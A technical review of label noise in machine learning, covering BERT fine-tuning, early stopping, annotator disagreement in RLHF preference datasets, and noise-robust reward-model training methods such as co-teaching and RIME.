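Fine-tuning a language model differs from training an image classifier from random parameters, because the language model already has good representations and sees the labelled data only a few times. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways of handling noise on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. The researchers stopped training each method and the plain baseline at the epoch with the best score on a validation set whose labels were also noisy. They gave co-teaching the true noise rate and the matrix method the true transition matrix, information that users normally lack.

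AG-News sorts news articles into four topics, and IMDB sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Zhu and colleagues randomly corrupted the labels in both datasets. The Hausa and Yorùbá datasets contain news headlines labelled by keyword rules, such as one that assigns the topic "Africa" to any headline that names an African country.

| Data and noise | No early stopping | Early stopping only | Co-teaching | True transition matrix |
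|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, symmetric 40% | 84.48 | **92.40** | 92.18 | 92.25 |
| AG-News, symmetric 70% | 43.78 | **85.49** | 84.74 | 83.90 |
| AG-News, pair 45% | 64.74 | 88.94 | 87.99 | **92.93** |
| IMDB, 40% | 65.05 | 85.88 | **89.36** | 87.13 |
| IMDB, 45% | 58.97 | 80.12 | **83.77** | 78.82 |
| Yorùbá, keyword rules, 33% | 63.88 | 64.72 | 61.37 | **65.96** |
| Hausa, keyword rules, 50% | 46.98 | 46.97 | 31.65 | 46.58 |

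On the corrupted datasets, most of the improvement came from stopping early, and the other methods raised or lowered accuracy by less than four points. Co-teaching did best on IMDB, which has two classes, as preference data does. However, the baseline's accuracy on IMDB varied by several points between runs, and using clean validation labels to decide when to stop would have raised it by about 1.7 points at 40% noise, which is half of co-teaching's lead.

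Keyword errors were much more harmful. Accuracy on Hausa fell from 83.55% with clean labels to 46.97% with keyword labels, and co-teaching lowered it by another 15 points. For one Hausa topic, wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. A keyword rule is also easy for a language model to learn, so a headline that the rule mislabels can have a small loss. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the losses separated correct from wrong labels well on AG-News, even at 70% noise, but much less well on the two keyword datasets. None of the four methods improved the separation.

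The labels in this experiment came from keyword rules, so it does not measure how BERT copes with human mistakes. BERT-base is also small by current standards, with 110 million parameters. Still, the results weaken the case for elaborate methods when a pretrained model trains briefly on randomly corrupted labels. Such a model reaches its best accuracy before it memorises much, so the methods have little memorisation to prevent.

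These methods can still help a network that starts with good representations. DivideMix had a small lead on Clothing1M with a network pretrained on ImageNet, although the lead was partly due to other causes. The network had a single warm-up epoch, and each of the run's 80 epochs used only 1,000 batches of 32 images. The whole run therefore drew about 2.6 million images, equivalent to less than three passes through the dataset of one million. With the frozen DINOv2 features that Li and Wang used, co-teaching helped against random errors but did great harm when the errors were confusions between similar-looking diagnoses. Pretraining seems to reduce the damage from random errors without solving the problem of errors that a model can learn as a pattern.

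### Tuning without clean labels

Many published accuracies depend on information that someone with only noisy labels would not have: the noise rate, clean validation images for tuning a setting, or the test accuracy used to choose which epoch to report. Knowing the noise rate may matter least. When Chen and colleagues had co-teaching drop 20% of the examples in ANIMAL-10N, more than twice the dataset's estimated noise rate, it still beat standard training. Choosing the epoch matters more, because accuracy under standard training can fall by more than ten points after the best epoch.

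A noisy validation set can often find a good epoch. With two classes and random flips, a model whose true accuracy is a agrees with a share

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

of the noisy validation labels. This increases with a as long as ε is below 0.5, so the most accurate model also has the highest expected score. The differences shrink, however. At ε = 0.4, models with true accuracies of 80% and 85% would score 56% and 57%, and a small validation set could easily rank them the wrong way round. Zhu and colleagues found that noisy validation usually cost less than half a point at moderate noise rates and about two points at the highest. The formula also assumes that validation errors are random. If they follow the same pattern as the training errors, a model that has learned the pattern gets a higher score for it.

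*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) describes Label Wave, an early-stopping method that needs no validation set. It counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns shared patterns and its predictions settle. It rises again when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions on other examples. Label Wave averages the count over several recent epochs and selects the model from the epoch where this average reaches its first minimum.

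In Label Wave's main experiments, the chosen model's accuracy was on average within one percentage point of the best epoch's. On the worst set of CIFAR-10N, the chosen model reached 75.98%, compared with 76.23% at the best epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Label Wave reached 81.61%, compared with 80.29% when 5% of the data was held out as a noisy validation set and 77.38% when 30% was. Part of this advantage comes from training on all the data. Someone using a validation set could do the same by retraining on the full dataset once they know the stopping epoch.

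Label Wave determines only when to stop training, and does not estimate the noise rate or choose λ_u. The 76% on CIFAR-10N is far below DivideMix's 92.56%, although the gap is approximate because the two experiments used different networks and settings. For image networks trained from random parameters, then, even a well-chosen stopping point recovers only part of what the full methods do. Label Wave also relies on accuracy peaking before the network fits the errors, which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not find in large, deep networks. A fine-tuning run of one or two epochs would have almost no epoch-to-epoch changes to count, so a user would have to compare predictions at shorter intervals.

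## When annotators disagree about two responses, is one of them wrong?

When workers relabelled the CIFAR images, researchers could find mistakes by comparing the new labels with the dataset's official ones. Preference pairs have no official labels, so researchers measure how often two people choose the same response, and they often treat disagreement as noise. Some of it is noise, but people also disagree because two responses are about equally good or because they want different things from an answer. Most datasets record too little to tell these cases apart.

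### How often people agree

The best-known low figure for agreement comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on about 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison used only about 320 pairs, so chance could move the figure by five points either way. The researchers also suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

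OpenAI found higher agreement in two papers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time. Their agreement with OpenAI's researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not explain the higher agreement.

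Agreement in later datasets falls in much the same range. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer. The student annotators of *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) hired native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings and collected four annotations per pair, but agreement between each annotator and the others was still only 67.0%.

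Published agreement also depends on how much data the researchers discarded before measuring it. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences most. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for part of the first rise, but the team also kept only the three ratings closest to one another and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. The second rise came after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed, so the final kappa reflects the filtering as much as the annotators' agreement.

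### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that one response really is better and that two annotators err independently at rate ε. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε + 2ε².

Solving for ε gives (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2, where a is the agreement rate. The table lists ε for the agreement rates above.

| Data | Comparison | Agreement | Implied ε |
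|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.25 |
| Summaries | Labellers with one another | 72% | 0.17 |
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with one another | 72.6% | 0.16 |
| InstructGPT | Second group with one another | 77.3% | 0.13 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Crowdworkers with one another | 69.0% | 0.19 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Crowdworkers with one another | 66.5% | 0.21 |
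| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students with one another | 70% | 0.18 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students with one another | 86% | 0.08 |

These error rates are correct only if both annotators have the same ε and their errors are independent. The first assumption is doubtful for HH-RLHF. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 0.37, not 0.25. The errors may not be independent either, because Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. If two annotators are misled by the same link, they agree but are both wrong, so the true ε can be higher than the formula's estimate.

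The true error rate can also be lower than the one calculated from agreement, because the formula for the probability of agreement, (1 − ε)² + ε², holds whether or not one response is better. If ε is the share of people who prefer the less popular response instead of the rate of mistakes, the probability is the same. If every pair of responses split annotators 75 to 25, two annotators who never made a mistake would agree 62.5% of the time.

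Majority voting does not show whether annotators disagree because some of them are wrong or because their preferences differ. In the summary data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A model in which everyone errs independently 17% of the time predicts about 78%, but so does a model in which every pair of summaries splits people 83 to 17 and nobody errs.

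### Mistakes, close calls and differences of opinion

When annotators disagree, a label is clearly wrong only if it was a mistake, meaning a choice the annotator would take back after reading more carefully or checking a fact. Some disagreements are close calls, where the two responses are so nearly equal that the same careful person might choose either one on different days. In other cases, both annotators may stand by their choices because they value different things or read the prompt differently.

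OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that similar outputs have no unambiguously correct ranking, and that labellers disagree on them even when they understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent. Such close calls probably become more common as models improve, because more pairs then consist of two good responses. Anthropic's reward model was less accurate when both responses had high scores, though this may also be because such pairs were rare in its training data.

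Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. When crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* had to give one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was only 61.65%. The formula would give an ε of 0.26 for this, compared with about 0.2 for the separate questions. A response can be more helpful but less safe than the other, and a single question leaves each worker to decide which matters more, so the higher ε need not mean that the workers were more careless.

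*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the paper's version of HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, including those that the published dataset left out. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

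Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
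| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotator error. The table only partly supports this, because it has no category for careless annotation. "Errors" refers to flaws in the responses, which some annotators missed or considered unimportant. Two responses almost always differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a reason for a disagreement even if one annotator chose at random. The definition of a diverging pair also leaves out disagreements in which every preference was slight, and many of those are presumably close calls. The shares therefore show that annotators have many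 possible reasons to disagree, but they do not measure how much disagreement comes from each of the three sources.

Inconsistent ratings from one annotator are better evidence of unreliable labels than disagreement between annotators, who may have different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same annotator's ratings of near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a request is, 17% of the ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded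 version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the rating had moved by 15 points or more. They attributed 57% of these to the annotator having no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and could reasonably have formed a different one. These percentages describe only the contradictory ratings, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. Ratings are also harder to repeat than choices. An annotator who rates two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has changed both ratings by 20 points but still prefers the same response.

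Using expert annotators does not necessarily remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that mental health experts judge responses differently because they hold different clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings cannot resolve this. By contrast, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models disagreement about how good the two responses are, as long as their order stays the same, and classes logically inconsistent labels as errors. Under such a rule, much of what Zhang, Wang and colleagues call diverging preferences would not count as legitimate disagreement.

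### Why one label per pair is not enough

Suppose that, for a certain kind of pair, 60% of the labels name response A. Perhaps 60% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes. Or perhaps 70% prefer A and annotators record the wrong choice 25% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. In general, if a share p of people prefer A, the share of labels naming A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

and a single observed share cannot determine both p and ε. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward margin of 0.41 in both cases, although a margin of 0.85 would match people's actual preferences in the second. Collecting more pairs with one label each would only measure the 60% more precisely.

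A second label from a different person does not help here either, because two people would agree 52% of the time in both cases. Asking the same person again does help, as the table shows, assuming that people do not remember their first answer and that their mistakes are independent.

| What lies behind the labels | Labels naming A | Two people agree | One person repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
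| 60% prefer A, no mistakes | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 70% prefer A, 25% flips | 60% | 52% | 62.5% |
| Close call, everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone prefers A, 40% flips | 60% | 52% | 52% |

The last two rows are the same in every column, so we could not tell a close call from a clear preference with very careless annotators by collecting more repeated choices. We would need other evidence, such as whether the same annotators do well on pairs with a known answer or become more consistent when they have more time. Misreading the instructions is a different problem, because an annotator who does so repeats the same wrong choice and looks like someone with a firm opinion.

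Labels from several people show whether a split comes from disagreement about each pair or from differences between pairs. Suppose a reward model is trained on a group of similar pairs in which 60% of the labels favour the longer response. Every pair might divide people 60 to 40, or the longer response might be plainly better in 60% of the pairs and plainly worse in the rest. Two annotators per pair would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. If they always agree, the reward model needs to learn what distinguishes the pairs, and discarding the less common labels would remove the examples it needs to do so.

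Knowing who gave each label helps more, because it connects one person's choices across many pairs. A careless annotator disagrees with others on all kinds of pairs, including easy ones, while an annotator who likes short answers disagrees mainly when the responses differ in length. Seeing such patterns requires many labels per person and some pairs labeled by more than one person. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, which would suit this analysis, but HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, who rarely rated the same samples.

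### What an automated noise estimate counts

Since repeated labels are expensive, some researchers estimate noise with software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets before testing their training method, SelectiveRM.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
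|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier's predictions to find wrong labels. In its basic form, it sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the classifier gives that class on examples labelled with it. It flags a label when the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. This finds a fish labelled "dog", but it also counts close calls and minority opinions as errors. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on every pair of responses, nobody makes a mistake, and the classifier learns these probabilities perfectly. The average probability for a recorded label, and so the threshold, is then 0.52. Whenever an annotator sides with the 40%, the classifier gives the other response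 0.6, so Cleanlab would report 40% noise in a dataset with no errors.

The two highest estimates may have a second cause. SelectiveRM scores single responses, each labelled good or bad. Its 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, so each response probably became a separate example, labelled by whether it had won. If so, a poor response that beat a worse one would be labelled good, and a fine response that lost to a better one would be labelled bad. A classifier that classified both responses correctly would contradict both labels, even though the original preferences were right. SHP also consists of comparisons, while the other three datasets have ratings.

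A low estimate of label error does not show that annotators would agree. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, and Cleanlab flagged 3.58% of its labels. When Wang, Dong and colleagues collected several ratings per response for its successor under similar guidelines, the kappa for helpfulness was initially only 0.465. Labels from a language model can look cleaner still, because a single model applies the same criteria throughout. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed (73.1%).

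*Two Minds Better Than One*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, cites a claim that 20–40% of open preference data is noisy. The same caution applies to this claim. Without repeated labels or a trusted check, such a figure may reflect disagreement or a weak classifier rather than wrong labels.

### Reward models for divided opinion

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's values or reading of the prompt. The paper shows that an ordinary reward model combines these different preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins against the alternatives.

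If every pair of options is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options by their actual wins.

This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model scores B highest and gives A only a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of people prefer A. On that pair, the majority's labels have the larger loss, so a small-loss filter would remove them first. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, but a similar effect could arise between kinds of response, such as short, long and cautious ones,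 if a reward model scores each kind in much the same way across prompts.

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, each response has a mean score and a variance, and the difference between two responses follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. If the mean difference is 0.4 in favour of A and the standard deviation is 0.4, the model predicts 59% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 29% of people strongly prefer A and 17% strongly prefer B. A model that gave each response a single score could not distinguish the first case, where most people see little difference, from the second, where many have strong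 and opposing preferences.

Training such a model requires several labels per pair, preferably including how strong each preference is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared theirs with ordinary reward models, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the table, "Detection" is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strongly opposed preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing would give 0.5.

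| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry on all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan's loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, their own loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

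Their version was as accurate as the ordinary model and, unlike either Bradley-Terry model, detected divided opinion better than chance. Its detection score was modest, at 0.58 to 0.62. It might help a developer choose pairs for extra annotation, but it is too unreliable for deciding which individual labels are mistakes.

Other models use the annotator's identity. The simplest gives each annotator a reliability k and sets the probability of a choice to σ(k·m), where m is the chosen response's score minus the other's. An annotator with k = 0 is guessing, and one with a high k follows the scores closely. This handles carelessness, but it gives a low k to anyone with unusual tastes, because the model uses the same scores for everyone. The alternative is to let the scores vary between annotators or groups, which needs much more data per person.

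The benefit may be small in a uniform group. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out. Individual tastes therefore seem to have mattered little on average. However, OpenAI had screened this team of about 40 contractors, and a few people with very different views may not be visible in an average.

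### Whose labels does a filter remove?

The main objection to denoising is that it can erase a real minority preference. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a filter that drops the 40% of labels that fit worst can remove every label for B. The reward model then sees only labels for A and learns a large margin, when the correct margin is 0.41, the log-odds of a 60/40 split.

How much this changes the language model depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(m/β), where m is the margin and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time with a margin of 0.41 and 95% of the time with a margin of 3. Developers often use much weaker penalties. Anthropic, for example, set the weight to 0.001. With that weight,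 the model would write A almost every time even with a margin of 0.41, if training reached the optimum. Much of the harm to the minority therefore comes from maximising a single score, with or without a filter. The filter also deletes the labels that a distributional or annotator-specific model would need.

The share of labels dropped also matters. Flips on clear pairs have the largest losses, as with the clear and ambiguous pictures, so a filter that drops only a few per cent of the data will mostly remove those flips. A developer who took Cleanlab's 38.97% for HH-RLHF as the noise rate would drop far more labels, including many minority choices. Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF pairs by their losses during training and classed pairs with unstable losses and near-random predictions as ambiguous. Inspection showed that people also found a number of these pairs hard to judge, but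 the method treats the whole group as noise.

Some evidence suggests that removing dissenting labels can affect some groups more than others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites DICES, a dataset in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety. Neither finding is about loss-based filters, which might remove different labels.

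Ghafouri and colleagues tested a filter that removes annotators who contradict themselves. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators therefore discarded a disproportionate share of permissive judgements, and it changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so the filter did not single out a recognisable group. The scale may partly explain the link between consistency and severity, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict an earlier rating. The result does not show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate.

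Defenders of filtering can reply that some labels are plainly careless, and that keeping them does not help represent anyone's values. One PRISM annotator gave a response that repeated the prompt a score of 47, and gave the same response a score of 1 another time. For many pairs, the choice also depends on which response is factually correct. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between ratings of correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, so an annotator who prefers a false answer has usually missed the error. However, that correlation was calculated after half the annotations had been removed.

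The reply is strongest for filters that use evidence of carelessness, such as failures on pairs with a known answer. It is weaker for filters that use only the loss, because a large loss shows that a label is unusual but not why. However, Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted even among people who passed attention checks, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

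## Can small-loss selection find wrong preference labels?

Small-loss selection can find a flip when one response is clearly better than the other, but not when the pair is a close call. The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Suppose the better response truly scores higher by a margin m. The loss on a correct label, −log σ(m), equals log(1 + e^(−m)). A flip changes the sign of m, so its loss is log(1 + e^m). The difference is

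log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = log e^m = m.

A flip therefore raises the loss by exactly the true margin.

| True margin | Loss if the label is correct | Loss if it is a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A cut-off of 1 would remove the flip at m = 3 and keep the other three labels. To also remove the flip at m = 0.2, the cut-off would have to lie between 0.60 and 0.80, and the reward model would have to estimate the margin very precisely. If its estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the flip gets a larger loss than the correct label 99.9% of the time at m = 3, but only 58% of the time at m = 0.2.

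Missing a flipped label does little harm when the two responses have similar scores. At a margin of m = 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 45% of labels will favor the lower-scoring response even without flips. A flipped label there pushes the margin down only slightly harder than a correct label pushes it up (gradient magnitudes of 0.55 and 0.45). At m = 3, it pushes about 20 times as hard.

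However, selection has to rely on the reward model's own estimate of the margin. If the true margin is 3 but the model estimates it as −1, the correct label has a loss of 1.31, while a flipped label would have a loss of only 0.31. Selection would then drop the correct label. The approach therefore depends on how often a large loss comes from a wrong label rather than from an error in the reward model.

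### Co-teaching with two reward models

Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which Zhang, Jing and colleagues introduced in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trains two reward models together:

1. Before each epoch, CRM sorts the preference pairs by reward margin, largest first, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.
2. In each batch, both models compute σ(m) for every pair, and each selects the share 1 − ε with the largest values. With a batch of 64 and ε = 0.4, that is about 38 pairs.
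3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other selected.

Zhang and colleagues call the second and third steps peer review. The loss is the negative logarithm of σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, so the pairs with the largest σ(m) have the smallest loss. Peer review is therefore the same exchange as in co-teaching, and the paper's appendix twice calls the method "coteaching".

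The easy-to-hard curriculum is new. It is meant to keep the two models at a similar level, because a much weaker model would select pairs poorly. But sorting can make selection less effective. If the batches follow the sorted order, flipped labels collect in the last batches, yet each model keeps the same share of every batch. With ε = 0.4 and a perfect ranking, the first 60% of batches would contain only correct labels, and CRM would drop 40% of those pairs. The remaining batches would contain only flipped labels, and CRM would keep 60% of those pairs. The selected pairs would then be 40% wrong, the same as the full dataset.

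This extreme case is unlikely to arise in the first epoch, when the models are untrained and the order is presumably close to random. It would matter more in the second epoch, which is the last in these experiments.

### What the filter treats as noise

Zhang and colleagues based CRM on an analysis of HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model for several epochs and recorded the mean and variance of each pair's loss and how often the model agreed with the pair's label. Most pairs were "robust", with a low and stable loss. "Non-robust" pairs had high losses and low accuracy. The rest were the "ambiguous" pairs mentioned earlier, whose losses were unstable.

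In Zhang and colleagues' example of a robust pair, a user asks whether the assistant approves of littering, and the preferred response says no and suggests a bin. In their ambiguous pair, a user says he is marrying his sister, and both responses congratulate him. In their non-robust pair, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the preferred response gives advice while the other refuses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that non-robust pairs may contradict human values, but an annotator judging only helpfulness could reasonably have preferred the advice.

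They then trained separate reward models on half-size sets of robust, ambiguous and non-robust pairs, and used each reward model to train a language model. The robust set produced a better language model than the full dataset, and the other two produced worse ones. The high-loss pairs were therefore less useful for training, but this doesn't show that their labels were wrong.

### Results on preference data

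Zhang and colleagues tested CRM with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained for two epochs with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often the model scored the preferred response higher on the training dataset's test set and on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs. For Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, they reported only RewardBench results.

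| Training data | Added flips | Own test set, standard | Own test set, CRM | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 68.05 | **72.39** | 66.53 | **77.63** |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 66.47 | **70.43** | 65.78 | **76.19** |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 59.99 | **61.12** | 64.42 | **74.36** |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 72.60 | **73.60** | 71.76 | **74.61** |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 67.26 | **71.70** | 70.19 | **73.98** |
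| UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.60 | **64.10** | 66.53 | **72.14** |
| Skywork-Reward | 0% | – | – | 83.85 | **86.16** |
| Skywork-Reward | 20% | – | – | 69.41 | **78.83** |
| Skywork-Reward | 40% | – | – | 60.60 | **69.44** |

CRM beat standard training in every comparison, but the HH-RLHF results are weak evidence that it finds flips. If CRM gained by finding flips, its lead should grow as flips are added. On RewardBench, the lead was 11.1 points with no added flips and 9.9 points with 40%. On HH-RLHF's own test set, whose labels are also noisy, the lead shrank from 4.3 points to 1.1. Even with 40% of its labels flipped, CRM scored higher on RewardBench than standard training did on the original labels, so something other than removing the added flips must explain much of the gain. The Skywork-Reward results fit this pattern better, with a lead of 2.3 points on the original data and about 9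 points at both noise levels.

The ten-point gain on RewardBench at 40% flips also comes mainly from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 72.49% to 86.15%. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 81.43% to 85.20%, but it fell from 71.19% to 68.87% on safety and from 44.08% to 34.92% on a set of deliberately difficult chat pairs. A plain average of the four categories rises by only 1.5 points, from 67.3% to 68.8%. No single weighting of the four scores gives both published totals, so either the totals were calculated with different weights for the tests within each category or one of the figures is wrong.

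At least one other figure looks like a copying error. The standard model has the same RewardBench total, and the same four category scores, for UltraFeedback with 40% flips as for HH-RLHF with no added flips. On two other benchmarks, RMB and RM-Bench, CRM led by 1.3 to 4.0 points with 40% flips, which is probably a better guide to its typical benefit.

To test the exchange, Zhang and colleagues let each model select its own training pairs, a variant they call self-review. It did worse than CRM on HH-RLHF, as did versions without peer review or without the curriculum. They show these results only in a graph. In another test, they paired a larger model with a smaller one, and both did better than they did with standard training.

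A better reward model matters only if it leads to a better language model. In a preliminary simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained one language model using a reward model trained on preference labels with no added flips, and another using a reward model trained with 30% added flips. The first language model had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. To test CRM, they trained the reward models on HH-RLHF and used a GPT-4 model to compare the resulting language models' answers with those of a supervised baseline on 300 prompts.

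| Task | Standard reward model, win / tie / loss | CRM, win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 32 / 43 / 25 | 44 / 42 / 14 |
| Harmlessness | 40 / 39 / 21 | 55 / 29 / 16 |
| Summarisation | 31 / 42 / 27 | 51 / 37 / 12 |

The same selection works with DPO if the model's implicit margin replaces the reward margin. With 40% added label flips, CRM raised DPO's win rate from 70% to 80% on helpfulness and from 29% to 43% on summarisation. On harmlessness, wins rose from 61% to 71%, but losses also rose from 9% to 17%, so the net benefit was small.

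### Robot control

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences have tried the same idea. The annotator compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour instead of two written responses. In most experiments the annotator is a program with access to the task's true reward, so a flipped label is unambiguously wrong.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sorts labels using two thresholds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recorded label and the predicted preference. When the label marks one clip as preferred, this divergence equals the loss, −log σ(m). RIME keeps labels below the lower threshold, flips those above the upper one, and discards the rest. The upper threshold is 6.9, so RIME flips such a label only when the model gives it a probability below 0.001.

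The lower threshold comes from a theorem. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every flip has a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), or roughly −log ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.2, correct labels have losses of at most 0.2 and flips have losses of at least 1.71. But a single correctly labelled close call with m = 0.2 raises ρ to 0.60 and lowers the minimum loss for flips to 0.80. The gap between these two limits always equals the smallest margin among the pairs, so the theorem has the same limitation as the derivation above.

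RIME updates ρ during training and adds a tolerance that starts high and then shrinks, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and new clips can have large losses even with correct labels. It also warm-starts the reward model by training it, before any labels arrive, to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so its first selections do not depend on random parameters.

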